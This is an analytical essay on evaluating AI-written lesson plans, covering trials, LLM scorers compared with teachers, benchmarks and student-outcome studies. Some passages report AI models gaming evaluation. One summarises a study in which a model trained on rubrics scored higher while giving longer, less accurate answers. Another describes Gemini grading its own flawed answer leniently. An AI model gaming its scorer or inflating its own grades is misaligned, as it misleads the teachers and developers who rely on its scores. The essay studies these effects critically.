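Low use makes a new tool's benefits harder to detect, but it also dilutes any harm, which helps the tool pass a non-inferiority test. If Aila made each lesson planned with it one standard deviation worse, but teachers used it for only 7% of lessons, the group's average would fall by just 0.07 standard deviations. A large enough trial would correctly find the group's lessons "no worse" on average, despite the harm to every lesson planned with Aila.

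The submitted materials may have included more Aila lessons than that. NFER invited teachers to share a small selection of their plans and resources, and some may have picked the ones they made with the tool being tested. To interpret the panel's verdict, readers need to know how many of the reviewed lessons involved Aila.

The comparison group could also use other AI tools, unlike the one in the ChatGPT trial. That comparison is useful to a school deciding whether to add Aila to what its teachers already use. But if AI tools tend to make lessons blander, both groups' lessons could have been blander, and the panel would see no difference between them. The result therefore can't show that AI in general doesn't harm quality. Becky Francis, EEF's chief executive, nevertheless says in the press release that two trials have shown AI can save time "without harming quality".

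Researchers could get a more direct answer by assigning lessons to Aila at random within each teacher's timetable. A teacher would list six lessons that needed planning from scratch, use Aila for a random three, and send in all six. This would remove most of the dilution and let each teacher serve as their own comparison. However, teachers might put less effort into the lessons they planned without Aila, and they would need to avoid using other AI tools for those lessons.

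An average for the whole group could also hide harm among the teachers who saved the most time. In the ChatGPT trial too, teachers with less confidence in the subject saved more time. Poet and Aston warn that checking AI output for accuracy may be a bigger task for these teachers. A panel would need enough of their lessons to judge as a separate group to find out whether they let more errors through.

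### Why the researchers did not test pupils

EEF originally asked for the ChatGPT trial to measure pupil attainment. Roy and colleagues calculated that detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations on a standardized science test would require 156 schools, more than twice as many as they eventually recruited.

But only about 33% of the test would cover topics that pupils studied during the trial. ChatGPT could hardly have improved their answers on the rest, so an effect of 0.2 on the relevant questions would be only about 0.07 on the whole test. The number of schools needed rises with the square of the reduction in the effect:

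$$156 \times \left(\frac{0.2}{0.07}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}270$$

EEF's grant for the Aila trial was £433,589, or about £4,000 per participating school. At that rate, a trial with 1,270 schools would cost roughly £5 million. The true cost could be lower, because some expenses don't grow with the number of schools, or higher, because the Aila trial didn't have to test pupils.

A test written for the topics taught would avoid this dilution, although schools that teach topics in different orders would need different versions. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would still require 156 schools. And because teachers used ChatGPT for only a third of lessons, an average effect of 0.2 would require an effect of about 0.6 in those lessons, which is a lot to expect from one quiz or activity.

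The researchers therefore measured planning time and lesson quality directly, and asked teachers how they thought using ChatGPT had affected pupils. Of the 68 teachers who answered a question about engagement, 35% agreed that ChatGPT had helped them engage their pupils and 49% neither agreed nor disagreed. These answers are weak evidence about learning, since a class can enjoy a quiz without learning much from it.

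The panel also couldn't assess whether teachers used any time ChatGPT saved them to help pupils in other ways. The researchers thought ChatGPT might help pupils this way or by improving the lessons, which reviewers might see in the materials. Only a measure of the pupils themselves would include both effects.

EEF's next trial, *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend*, will add some evidence from classrooms. Researchers plan to give some college departments guidance on Copilot in 2027, collect lesson materials from about half the teachers, and possibly observe lessons at a few colleges. EEF also has a £2.5 million fund for research on how generative AI affects learning, about half the approximate cost of the 1,270-school trial.

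## Automated scoring of AI lessons checked against teachers

A language model can score thousands of lessons quickly and cheaply, while a panel of teachers can discuss only a few dozen. Oak National Academy built an automated scorer for lessons from its AI assistant, Aila. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes running the scorer on 4,985 lessons and comparing some of its scores with teachers' scores. On quiz questions, the scorer matched a teacher's score 19% of the time, or 27% after the researchers rewrote its instructions.

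### From curriculum principles to scoring prompts

Oak had already written down, with examples, what it expects from each part of a lesson. The researchers used these expectations to write 24 criteria, of which 19 are scored from 1 to 5 and five are marked true or false. One criterion is whether the starter quiz tests prior knowledge, and another is whether the explanations address pupils' misconceptions.

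The prompt for each criterion gives the model the relevant part of the lesson and the pupils' age group, describes the scale, and asks for a written reason and a score. The original prompt for quiz answers described only scores of 1 and 5, so the model had to infer what 2, 3 and 4 meant.

The scorer ran on GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced. It scored 2,249 lessons that users had made with Aila and 2,736 that Aila had written without a user's help, in five subjects for pupils aged 5 to 16. Each lesson was scored on 24 criteria, making almost 120,000 scores in total. Oak told its teachers to expect each judgement to take about a minute, so the same work would have taken them roughly 2,000 hours.

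### Teachers score 311 quiz questions

The scorer consistently gave low scores to distractors, the wrong options in multiple-choice questions. The criterion, "answers are minimally different", requires distractors close enough to the right answer that pupils need a good understanding of the topic to reject them.

To check these scores, the researchers recruited 20 qualified teachers with an average of 14 years' experience, all of whom worked at Oak. The researchers had assigned questions without separating primary from secondary expertise, so they excluded one teacher's scores. The other 19 teachers scored 311 questions in their own subjects and gave a reason for each score. The automated scorer rated each question ten times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

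| Gap between scorer and teacher | Original prompt | Revised prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (19%) | 85 (27%) |
| 1 point | 96 (31%) | 104 (33%) |
| 2 points | 80 (26%) | 72 (23%) |
| 3 points | 58 (19%) | 37 (12%) |
| 4 points | 17 (5%) | 13 (4%) |
| Scorer lower than teacher | 232 (75%) | 193 (62%) |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.17 | 0.32 |

The researchers grouped the teachers' reasons by theme to revise the prompt. The most common fault was a right answer that stood out because of its tone. For example, one question asked for a positive impact of multinational food companies, and only one of the four answers was positive. In other questions, a word repeated from the question or a different grammatical form gave the answer away. In the new prompt, the researchers told the model to consider whether distractors were plausible, had something in common with the right answer and had a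 similar structure, and they included 11 scored examples.

One question asked what type of government France had immediately after the Revolution. The right answer was a constitutional monarchy, and the distractors were a democratic republic, an absolute monarchy and a socialist state. The teacher gave it a 4. With the original prompt, the scorer's average was 1.5, and the reason given was that the options are fundamentally different political systems. With the revised prompt, the average was 3.7.

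The original score was arguably a fair reading of "minimally different". The teacher seems to have judged whether a pupil might plausibly choose each answer, which is a different and better test of a distractor. Some of the improvement in agreement therefore probably came from correcting the criterion.

The second comparison used the same 311 questions whose ratings had shaped the new prompt, so agreement on new questions could be lower. The second-round kappa in the EQuIP study has the same weakness. Even on these 311 questions, the revised scorer differed from the teacher by at least two points 39% of the time.

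### Only one teacher per question

Clark and colleagues had time to get only one teacher's score for each question, so they couldn't measure how well the teachers agreed with each other. Without that figure, it is hard to say whether a kappa of 0.32 is good.

Suppose that two teachers scoring the same questions would have a weighted kappa of $r$, and that they differ only through random error. A scorer that always gave the average score of a very large group of these teachers would then agree with any one of them at about

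$$\kappa = \frac{2r}{1 + r}$$

If $r$ is 0.2, this ideal scorer would reach only 0.33, and Oak's scorer, at 0.32, would be nearly as good as possible. If $r$ is 0.8, the ideal scorer would reach 0.89, and Oak's would be poor. Having a second teacher score even 60 of the questions would have given a rough idea of which value is closer to the truth.

The teachers all worked for Oak and probably knew its curriculum principles well, so teachers elsewhere might disagree more with the scorer and with each other.

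### Experts check three models' reviews of science units

In *Judging the Judges*, He and colleagues had three models that are now old (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each review 12 science units on nine EQuIP criteria. For each criterion, the models gave a score from 0 to 3, reasons for it and suggestions for improvement. Two science education experts then marked whether they agreed with each part of every review.

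| Model | Average score given | Experts agreed with score | With reasons | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.81 | 84.3% | 84.7% | 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.18 | 37.0% | 81.6% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.96 | 87.1% | 92.1% | 88.9% |

The paper reports agreement by subject but not by individual criterion, so it can't show whether the models were better at judging scientific accuracy, for example, than relevance to students. The experts accepted about 65% of scores in Earth science and just over 70% in life and physical science. Agreement between the two experts was modest, with a kappa of about 0.29 in physical science and just under 0.5 in the other two subjects.

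Gemini's lead is less impressive than it looks because the researchers deliberately chose high-quality units. Gemini's average of 2.96 means it gave the top score at least 103 times out of 108. A program that gave every unit a 3 without reading it would probably have done about as well. Li and colleagues' dataset has a similar shortage of weak material.

The experts also saw each model's score before deciding whether they agreed with it. The Greek teachers who were shown a wrong mark often failed to correct it fully, so these experts might have agreed with the models less if they had scored the units before seeing the models' scores.

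He and colleagues argue that disagreement often reflects different ideas about good teaching and that researchers shouldn't treat it as noise. Their example is a third-grade lesson in which students build sculptures that balance on a point. One expert gave it a 3 because students predict, test and revise. The other gave it a 1 because nothing prompts students to use ideas such as force, so the lesson could become an arts-and-crafts exercise. The researchers want future tools to show teachers several models' reasoning instead of a single score.

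This account is convincing for the sculpture lesson, because the experts describe the same activity and differ over what makes it science. It is less convincing for the models. The researchers attribute the gap between Claude and the other two to different views of instructional quality, but the experts accepted 82% of Claude's reasons and only 37% of its scores. Claude may have applied a stricter standard for a 3. Researchers could test this by giving all three models the same detailed description of each score and checking whether the gap mostly disappears.

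### Rubrics written by a language model

*ELMES+* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automated writing the rubric as well as scoring. The system starts with four qualities based on at least 70 interviews with education experts: personalization, teaching method, creativity and values. For each teaching situation, a language model writes six to ten detailed criteria with good and bad examples. It then generates test answers, scores them, and rewrites any criteria that seem too strict, too lenient or unable to separate good answers from bad. The researchers used this process to write rubrics for 330 situations in 11 subjects.

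The system also rewrites the prompt that produces the test answers and keeps whichever version gets the highest average score. A version can score highest because its answers are better or because its criteria are easier to meet. As a safeguard, the system rescores a fixed set of answers with each new rubric and warns if the scores change a lot.

Eleven experts then scored answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The answers responded to four situations that experts had written by hand, including planning an interdisciplinary lesson, so the comparison is a better test of automated scoring than of the automatically built rubrics. The table shows the average scores for the lesson plans, out of 5.

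| Scored by | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | InnoSpark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.16 | 3.94 | 3.45 | 4.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.48 | 4.23 | 3.23 | 4.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.45 | 4.72 | 4.10 | 4.74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 | 4.85 | 4.35 | 4.87 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93 | 4.36 | 3.39 | 4.49 |

The experts and all four automated scorers gave the top two places to Gemini and InnoSpark, an education model that some of the same researchers helped develop. But the experts preferred GPT-4o's plan to DeepSeek's, while every automated scorer preferred DeepSeek's.

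Even this comparison may be wrong. The experts' averages and variances for Gemini, GPT-4o and InnoSpark are the same to three decimal places for lesson planning as for a separate tutoring task, so one set was probably copied by mistake. The lesson-planning numbers are more likely to be wrong, because the paper discusses Gemini's figure as a tutoring score.

Liu and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.87 to 0.89 for the experts, which they call very high reliability. If they calculated alpha across the 11 experts, it describes the reliability of the panel's average score. The corresponding figure for one expert would be about 0.4, so a school that asked a single expert could get a noticeably different answer.

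The paper also reports that the automated scorers were far more stable than people, with a variance of around 0.01 compared with 0.11 to 0.46 for the experts. But each model scored the same answers ten times, while the experts' variance appears to come from differences between people. One teacher scoring the same answers ten times would also give similar scores. For the lesson plans, the variance between the four automated scorers averages 0.18, the same as the experts' reported variance, so the score depends about as much on which automated scorer is used as on which expert is.

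In the tutoring task, Gemini misread the problem it was meant to help with. The other three automated scorers gave its answer between 1.57 and 2.66, but Gemini gave itself 4.01, which Liu and colleagues call severe self-preference. Yet the experts' average was 3.94, because they took off points for relevance but scored other qualities highly. Gemini's score was therefore the most accurate by the usual test of agreement with experts, though the other three scores seem more sensible for tutoring on the wrong problem.

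### Closer agreement in a 2026 benchmark

Agreement was much higher in a test with newer models. *ELBench* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and used Qwen3.6 to score their open-ended answers. On teaching tasks that included lesson planning, the weighted kappa between Qwen3.6 and the experts was 0.836, compared with 0.862 among the experts themselves.

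The better model is only one possible reason for the improvement over Oak's 0.32. Other possible reasons are that the three experts trained on shared examples, and that the researchers chose answers from across the score range and picked Qwen3.6 from five candidates because it agreed best with these experts. The experts had degrees in computer science or education technology, and the paper doesn't identify any as teachers. It also gives no separate figure for lesson plans.

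The 0.836 and 0.862 aren't directly comparable. The first compares the model with the three experts' combined verdict, which is more reliable than one person's, while the second compares individual experts with one another. A fourth expert as reliable as the other three would be expected to agree with the combined verdict at about 0.90, so Qwen3.6 did well, but probably not quite as well as another expert would.

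Newer models may also make the same mistakes as each other. In another part of the benchmark, ten models had to choose the best of four options in each of 500 classroom situations. In 105 of them, at least eight models chose the same answer, which differed from the experts' choice. In one, a classmate was being bullied and the teacher's goal was to build responsibility. The experts chose the reply that said standing by was itself wrong, while all ten models chose a gentler one about seeing the other person's perspective.

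Jiang and colleagues conclude that models favor a caring, question-asking style over the reply that fits the goal. Some of the 105 answers in the experts' key may be debatable, and choosing a reply is a different task from scoring a lesson. But if models have the same preference when they score lessons, averaging the scores of several models won't remove it.

### Tuning the scorer and Aila to the same teachers

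A scorer adjusted to match teachers will also reproduce their mistakes. If Oak's teachers all overestimate how tempting a particular wrong answer is to pupils, matching them more closely makes the scorer worse at identifying good questions. Measuring agreement can't reveal this, because the teachers' scores are the standard.

The problem grows when developers use the same judgements to improve the tool that writes the lessons. Oak put the findings from the quiz study into both Aila's prompt and the scorer's, according to Clark (2025) in *How do we ensure our AI-generated resources are high-quality?*. According to Oak National Academy's *Aila (Oak's AI Lesson Assistant)*, an official record from December 2024, Aila ran on the same version of GPT-4o as the scorer, and Oak used its automated tests to confirm that changes to Aila had worked.

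Aila could therefore score higher by following a rule it learned from the teachers, because the scorer had learned the same rule. The higher score would show that Aila had followed the rule, but not that the rule helps pupils. Clark, Dowland and colleagues write in *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?* that the change improved Aila's quiz questions, but they give no figures.

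One example in the revised scoring prompt gives a 5 to the distractors in a question about which material is "not commonly used" to make shell structures. Another of Oak's 24 criteria is that quiz questions should avoid negative phrasing. The example doesn't contradict that criterion, because it scores only the distractors, but a lesson writer that learned from it could copy the negative phrasing too.

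This is an ordinary way to develop AI tools. Learning Commons, which offers automated scorers for educational material, tells developers to use a scorer's reasons to revise their prompt, generate the text again and recheck it. It also says the developer should decide what is right.

The clearest evidence that a model can learn to score higher without giving better answers comes from medical and science questions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to get higher scores on detailed rubrics. In the medical test with the stronger of two automated scorers, three newer models that used the rubric chose the trained model's answer over the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same three models judged overall quality without the rubric, they chose the original model's answer on 78.4% of questions.

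After training, the model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to including something, such as a fact or a warning, and under 9% went to avoiding errors or other faults. A lesson rubric that rewards plans for including objectives, misconceptions, checks and extension tasks could similarly encourage plans that are too long to teach in the time available.

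Editing a prompt, as Oak did, gives a model much less opportunity to exploit a scorer than hundreds of rounds of training. The judges in the medical test were also language models, so people might have preferred the longer answers. Still, the experiment shows that a more accurate scorer doesn't solve the problem if the rubric leaves out something important.

Scoring one item at a time also misses repetition. Tan and colleagues found that extra training on a curriculum's problems made models' wording more varied but did not broaden the kinds of task they produced. Every question in a set could get a high score even if pupils did almost the same thing each time.

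To avoid this circularity, Oak could keep some questions out of both prompts and have new teachers from outside the organization score them. It could also look at which answers pupils choose. If almost no one picks a distractor, it probably isn't plausible, however the teachers and the scorer rated it.

### What cheap, consistent scores are good for

Despite these limits, automated scoring can still help decide what people should check. A scorer can apply the same prompt to every lesson overnight, and developers can run it again whenever they change the tool. Even a scorer that is consistently too harsh can compare two versions of Aila, because the harshness affects both equally. The comparison is misleading only if the new version changes something that the scorer misjudges.

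Clark and colleagues argue that a scorer should be too harsh rather than too lenient, because a harsh scorer flags more possible problems. With the revised prompt, the scorer gave a 1 to 78% of the questions that teachers had given a 1, but only 22% of its 1s matched the teacher's score. A reviewer who checked every question the scorer gave a 1 would have to read four or five to find each match, and would still miss about a fifth of the worst questions.

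Filtering seems to work better in *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale* (2026), where a panel of models rejects about 36% of AI-written exercises before students see them. Eight experienced teachers reviewed 446 exercises that had passed, and rated 86.5% good and 2.2% factually incorrect. On the 37 exercises that more than one teacher labeled, the kappa for agreement between teachers was 0.54.

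The teachers didn't review any rejected exercises, so the study can't show how much the filter helped. If 86% of the rejected exercises were good too, the panel was rejecting them almost at random. Teachers could settle this in a few hours by labeling 100 rejected exercises mixed with 100 that had passed.

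## Student outcomes in a Turkish trial and what expert ratings leave out

Teachers and automated scorers both judge the lesson content itself. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (2026), Sungu, Lira and Duckworth instead measured outcomes for students whose teachers received an AI assistant. Those students found their courses less interesting and enjoyable than other students did. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell in the classes of teachers with a weaker record.

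The researchers measured effects on students that a panel reading the materials could easily miss. But they didn't rate any lessons, so the trial can't show that well-rated lessons teach badly.

### 193 teachers in a Turkish school chain

The trial ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 in a chain of private middle and high schools, according to Barshay (2026) in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. It drew on materials from Turkey's national curriculum and had ready-made options for tasks such as planning, homework and feedback. Teachers got an hour of training.

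According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a newsletter article, the researchers randomly assigned whole subject departments because colleagues often share materials. The 85 departments, in 14 schools, either carried on as usual, received the assistant, or received the assistant and emails encouraging teachers to use it. The analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students. Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*, reports more than 14,000 student-course observations, or about five courses per student, so many students probably had some teachers with the assistant and some without.

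About 66% of teachers' conversations with the assistant were about producing materials, such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only 16% were about teaching decisions, such as how to correct a misconception. The median conversation had two prompts, which suggests that teachers rarely asked for improvements, although they may have edited the results elsewhere.

### Motivation, confidence and exam scores

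The table shows the main effects in standard deviations. If a result is significant at the 5% level, its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, so the interval can't extend past twice the estimate. The last column gives this limit for each result, assuming that all three were significant at that level. The actual intervals may be narrower.

| Outcome | Students | Effect | Outer limits of the 95% interval |
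|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | All | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0 |
| Exam scores | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.129 | −0.26 to 0 |
| Confidence | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.183 | −0.37 to 0 |

The effect on motivation is small. If ratings were roughly normally distributed, a random student in the AI group would report higher motivation than a random student in the comparison group about 47% of the time. The researchers didn't measure motivation before the trial, so they couldn't check whether the groups started out equally motivated. Random assignment makes a large initial difference unlikely, but with only 85 departments, a small one could arise by chance.

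The decline was larger among teachers who already used AI heavily. This is slightly puzzling, because heavy users in the comparison group could keep using their own AI tools, so the assistant should have made less difference for heavy users. Perhaps they used it much more than their colleagues did.

The researchers classed teachers as "lower-performing" by comparing their earlier class results with those of other teachers in the same department. With 193 teachers in 85 departments, the average department had 2.3 teachers, so the label often means that a teacher's classes had scored below those of one or two colleagues. Those classes may have scored lower because they had weaker students rather than a weaker teacher.

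The exams were also too easy to measure some changes. Pedro (2026) notes in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?* that scores were very high in both groups. A student who would have scored 98 out of 100 has almost no room to improve, and one whose understanding slips from excellent to good may still score 98. The unchanged average is therefore weak evidence that the assistant did no harm.

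Easy exams could have produced the difference between stronger and weaker teachers. If the assistant had slightly reduced learning in every class, scores would have fallen mainly in classes that weren't already near the top of the scale. But confidence also fell among students of lower-performing teachers, and that result doesn't depend on the exam scale, so easy exams are less likely to be the full explanation.

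### Why the trial does not prove that good ratings mislead

No panel read the Turkish materials, and the trial had different teachers, pupils and tools from the English trials, in which blind panels found no sign of lower quality. This result therefore doesn't show that those panels missed the damage. The Turkish trial also compared this assistant with whatever teachers chose to do otherwise, which could include using ChatGPT.

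Sungu gave Barshay two possible explanations. The AI output may have been "not good enough", which an expert panel might well have noticed. Or the materials may have been technically acceptable but no longer in the teacher's own style, which a panel might have missed.

| Possible cause of the decline | What a panel would probably see |
|---|---|
| The materials were poor | Low scores |
| The materials were sound but generic | Good scores for each lesson, with the sameness visible only across many lessons |
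| Teachers had thought less about the lesson and explained it less well | Good scores |
| Teachers didn't adapt the materials to their class | Good scores, unless the panel knew the class |

To find out which of these happened, the researchers would have needed to collect the materials and record some lessons.

Two teachers can teach different lessons from the same plan. Suppose a mathematics plan tells the teacher to ask which is larger, 3/8 or 1/3, and allow three minutes for discussion. One student says 3/8, "because eight is bigger than three". A teacher who has thought about the question will notice that the answer is right but the reason is wrong, and may ask the student to compare 3/8 with 1/2. Another teacher hears the answer given in the plan's notes and moves on. Both lessons would get the same rating because experts rate the plan.

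Teachers also change the document itself. EducationHQ's *Teachers spend ‘ironic’ amount of time re-working AI material* reports on interviews with 57 teachers in Australia and Sweden, many of whom described checking, reworking and sometimes rejecting what AI produced. A rating of the raw output would understate the quality of the material these teachers' students get. When a teacher uses the output unchanged, the rating covers the document students receive but not the teacher's explanation, the follow-up questions or the students' reaction.

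Teachers' impressions are not a reliable substitute for measuring student outcomes. On average, teachers in the trial did not change their minds about whether AI helps students learn, but those who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic, and those who had used it less became more optimistic.

*Complementing Teachers* (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026) reports an early result from Colombia that points in the opposite direction. The study evaluated ShaIA, an AI lesson-planning platform that suggests ways to teach students at different levels in the same mathematics class. After about three months, students in schools with the platform scored roughly 0.2 standard deviations higher. The estimate comes from only 29 of the trial's 158 schools, which were not chosen at random. Some schools also switched groups or declined to take part, which weakened the original random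 assignment. Still, the result is a reason not to generalize the Turkish findings to all AI planning.

### Expert-designed lessons raised mathematics scores

If expert judgement is related to learning, giving teachers lessons that experts consider excellent should help students. *Can Online Off-the-Shelf Lessons Improve Student Outcomes?* (Jackson and Makarin, 2018) tested this in three Virginia school districts, before teachers had access to generative AI. The lessons came from Mathalicious, a curriculum in which students work on real-world questions. In one lesson, they use data on video game consoles to learn about exponential growth.

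The experiment involved 363 middle school teachers and 27,613 students in 2013–14. One group of teachers received free access to the lessons. A second group also received support through email reminders, webinars and an online discussion group, and a third continued as usual. The intervals in the table come from standard errors in an earlier version of the paper (Jackson and Makarin, 2017).

| Group | Effect on mathematics scores | 95% confidence interval | Extra lessons taught |
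|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 | 0.7 |
| Access and support | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 1.9 |

The intervals overlap too much to tell how much the support added. Teachers hardly attended the live webinars, so the reminders may have mattered more than the training. The counts of lessons taught are also uncertain, because only about a fifth of teachers completed both surveys and the researchers had to estimate the numbers for the rest.

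Two districts had picked some teachers in advance to receive the lessons. With those teachers excluded, the effects were 0.04 and 0.10. English scores barely changed in either group, which suggests that the mathematics gains came from the lessons rather than from a general difference between the groups.

Each lesson takes several class periods, and the supported group spent only about seven extra days on these lessons, so an effect of 0.09 on a test covering the whole year is impressive. Students in that group were also more likely to say that mathematics had real-life uses and that their teacher spent time with them individually. They reported slightly more interest in mathematics, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

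The effect was about 0.11 for the weakest 60% of teachers and faded towards zero among the best. This is the reverse of the Turkish pattern, although Jackson and Makarin defined weaker teachers differently, using class results from the year of the experiment.

The contrast may arise because a finished lesson is equally good whoever downloads it, while the quality of an AI lesson depends on what the teacher asks for and notices. A teacher who can't recognize a weak explanation may improve by using an expert's instead, but not by generating another one with AI.

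In Virginia, teachers who used other people's lessons got better results. This also counts against part of Kirschner's argument that teachers lose valuable thinking when they outsource preparation, whether to AI or to a colleague who has already done the groundwork. The main danger may be in borrowing lessons that nobody has thought through.

Jackson and Makarin compared one set of admired lessons with ordinary practice. They didn't test whether students learn more from a lesson rated 3.4 than from one rated 3.0, and they didn't include equally admired lessons based on explicit instruction. Their experiment supports experts' broad judgements about quality more than any particular rubric.

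### Curriculum choice and classroom observation

Jackson and Makarin also cite a large randomized comparison of four mathematics curricula by Agodini and colleagues (2013), in which three curricula did better than the fourth. The choice of materials can therefore affect learning even when all the options are published programs. To test expert ratings, researchers would also have to find out whether a panel could have identified the weakest curriculum beforehand. A panel guessing among four would be right a quarter of the time, so the test would need many more curricula.

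There is more evidence about experts who watch teachers. Gargani and Strong (2014) report in *Can We Identify a Successful Teacher Better, Faster, and Cheaper?* that the Gates Foundation gave more than $45 million to the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project in late 2009. Trained observers scored lessons on five instruments, and the project's researchers compared the scores with value-added, an estimate of how much more a teacher's students gain on tests than similar students elsewhere.

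The National Education Policy Center's review of the project lists the correlations between teachers' observation scores and their value-added estimates. Adjusted for noise in the value-added estimates, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.34 in mathematics and 0.09 to 0.12 in English. If both measures were normally distributed, the teacher with the higher observation score in a random pair would also have the higher value-added 54% to 61% of the time in mathematics. In English, this would happen 53% to 54% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance.

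A single visit is also a poor basis for judging a teacher. NCTQ's *RE teacher evaluations* reports that the project found a need for three or, more safely, four observations a year. This was because a teacher's scores varied greatly from lesson to lesson depending on what was being taught, not because the observers lacked skill.

Suppose one observation has a reliability, or ICC, of 0.30. The average of four would then have a reliability of

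$$\frac{4 \times 0.30}{1 + 3 \times 0.30} = 0.63$$

Having more people watch the same lesson would help much less, for the same reason that adding raters couldn't make up for having only one layup plan per model.

Raters of lesson plans have less information than the MET observers, who could see how the teacher explained things and how the students responded, so the raters probably wouldn't predict a teacher's results any better. They may be more accurate when predicting what students will learn about one topic from one lesson, because a year's test results depend on much besides any single lesson.

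The MET findings also leave a role for observation. A combination of observations, student surveys and earlier test gains identified teachers with larger student gains better than master's degrees or years of experience did. NCTQ adds that student surveys were the best single measure apart from value-added itself. Students see every lesson, while observers see a few and people who rate lesson documents see none.

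### The case for expert ratings

The strongest reason to have experts read AI-generated lessons is that they can stop some mistakes before any child sees them. A teacher should immediately reject a chemistry plan that tells students to mix bleach with an acid, because the mixture releases chlorine gas. Nobody should test such a plan in a trial. Teachers should also reject a false account of a religion or an invented quotation, even if it would make no difference to exam scores.

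Tests also miss things that schools care about. In the Turkish trial, the fall in motivation didn't show up in the exam average, and the researchers found it only because they asked students. A civics exam might test whether students can name the branches of government but not whether they can weigh evidence fairly. Experts can at least check a lesson plan for activities in which students practice weighing evidence, although they can't tell from the plan whether students will learn to do it.

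Expert ratings are also much faster to get than student outcomes. Students in Turkey used materials from a GPT-4o-based assistant in spring 2025, but the results came out in June 2026, by which time schools had newer models. A panel can read lessons from a new model in a week and identify which parts need work, while exam scores would show only that something had gone wrong.

Expert review can catch a dangerous instruction in a lesson, which is useful whether or not total scores predict learning. But choosing one AI tool over another because its lessons average 3.4 instead of 3.0 assumes that students will learn more from the higher-rated lessons.

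### How to test whether ratings predict learning

Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* counted more than 800 relevant papers by October 2025 but still called research on the effects on students and educators "extremely limited". To test ratings directly, researchers could randomly assign rated lessons to classes:

1. Choose six topics that all the classes will study anyway, and collect 20 lessons on each, half of them written with AI and half by people. Include ordinary lessons as well as good ones.
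2. Remove any lesson with unsafe or false content. Then have four teachers score the other lessons blind, and keep the scores secret from everyone who will teach them.
3. Recruit 100 classes and give each one a randomly chosen lesson on every topic, so that the same teacher uses some high-rated and some low-rated lessons.
4. Test students before each lesson, just after it and a month later, with questions by people who haven't seen the lessons. Also ask students how interesting the lesson was.
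5. Record a sample of lessons and collect the materials that teachers really used.

Because every class gets lessons with a range of ratings, differences between teachers largely cancel out. The researchers would then estimate

$$\text{test score} = \text{class} + \text{topic} + \beta \times \text{rating} + \gamma \times \text{AI} + \text{error}$$

with an adjustment for the first test. Here $\beta$ is the extra learning that goes with a rating one standard deviation higher. $\gamma$ is the difference between AI and human lessons with the same rating. A negative $\gamma$ would mean that students learn less from AI lessons than their scores suggest, perhaps because raters give credit for polish.

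The number of different lessons matters as much as the number of classes. Suppose that lessons with the same rating differ in their effect on learning by 0.1 standard deviations, and that one class's average on one topic varies by 0.3 for other reasons. With $L$ lessons on $T$ topics, each taught to $m$ classes, the standard error of $\beta$ is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.1^2 + 0.3^2 / m}{L - T}}$$

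The table shows the smallest $\beta$ that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting. All the designs use 100 classes and six topics.

| Lessons per topic | Classes per lesson | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 |

Twenty lessons per topic is sensible, since 50 would add a lot of reading for little extra precision. If four raters each read all 120 lessons at 15 minutes per lesson, they would need 120 hours in total. The study could detect a $\gamma$ of about 0.09, which is less precise because it compares only two kinds of lesson.

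This is far smaller than the 1,270 schools that the English ChatGPT trial might have needed to test pupils, because each test would cover only what the class had just studied. Using both high- and low-rated lessons in every class also reduces the sample needed. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), a trial of an AI tutor for students in Sierra Leone, detected an effect of 0.258 standard deviations with 48 classrooms. But the reported p-value of 0.029 implies a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.49, so the benefit could be trivial or very large.

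Random assignment has a precedent in the MET project, where, according to *Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, teachers agreed to be randomly assigned to classes so that researchers could test whether earlier measures predicted students' results. Randomly assigning lessons should be easier, though some teachers would object to using a plan they disliked. They should be free to refuse, as long as the researchers still count the class in the group it was originally assigned to.

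If the estimate of $\beta$ were zero, its 95% interval would be about −0.03 to 0.03. Schools could then keep using experts to find errors but stop choosing between lessons by their total scores. If the estimate were 0.10, a higher rating would be a useful guide, and the researchers could check which criteria contributed most to the prediction. They might find that only four of a rubric's twelve criteria are needed.

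Either result would be harder to interpret if teachers changed the lessons. Good teachers may fix a low-rated plan before using it, which would make the rating look unimportant. The researchers could ask half the teachers to follow the plans closely and let the other half adapt them, then compare $\beta$ in the two groups. Detecting a difference in $\beta$ as small as the effects in the table would take about four times as many classes and lessons.

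A study of single lessons also can't test Sungu's suggestion that students tire of uniform materials, since one generic worksheet may do no harm when the rest of the course is in the teacher's own voice. To test this, the researchers would have to assign whole units for a term and measure motivation at the start as well as the end. They would also need a harder exam than the Turkish one, so that strong students' scores had room to rise or fall.
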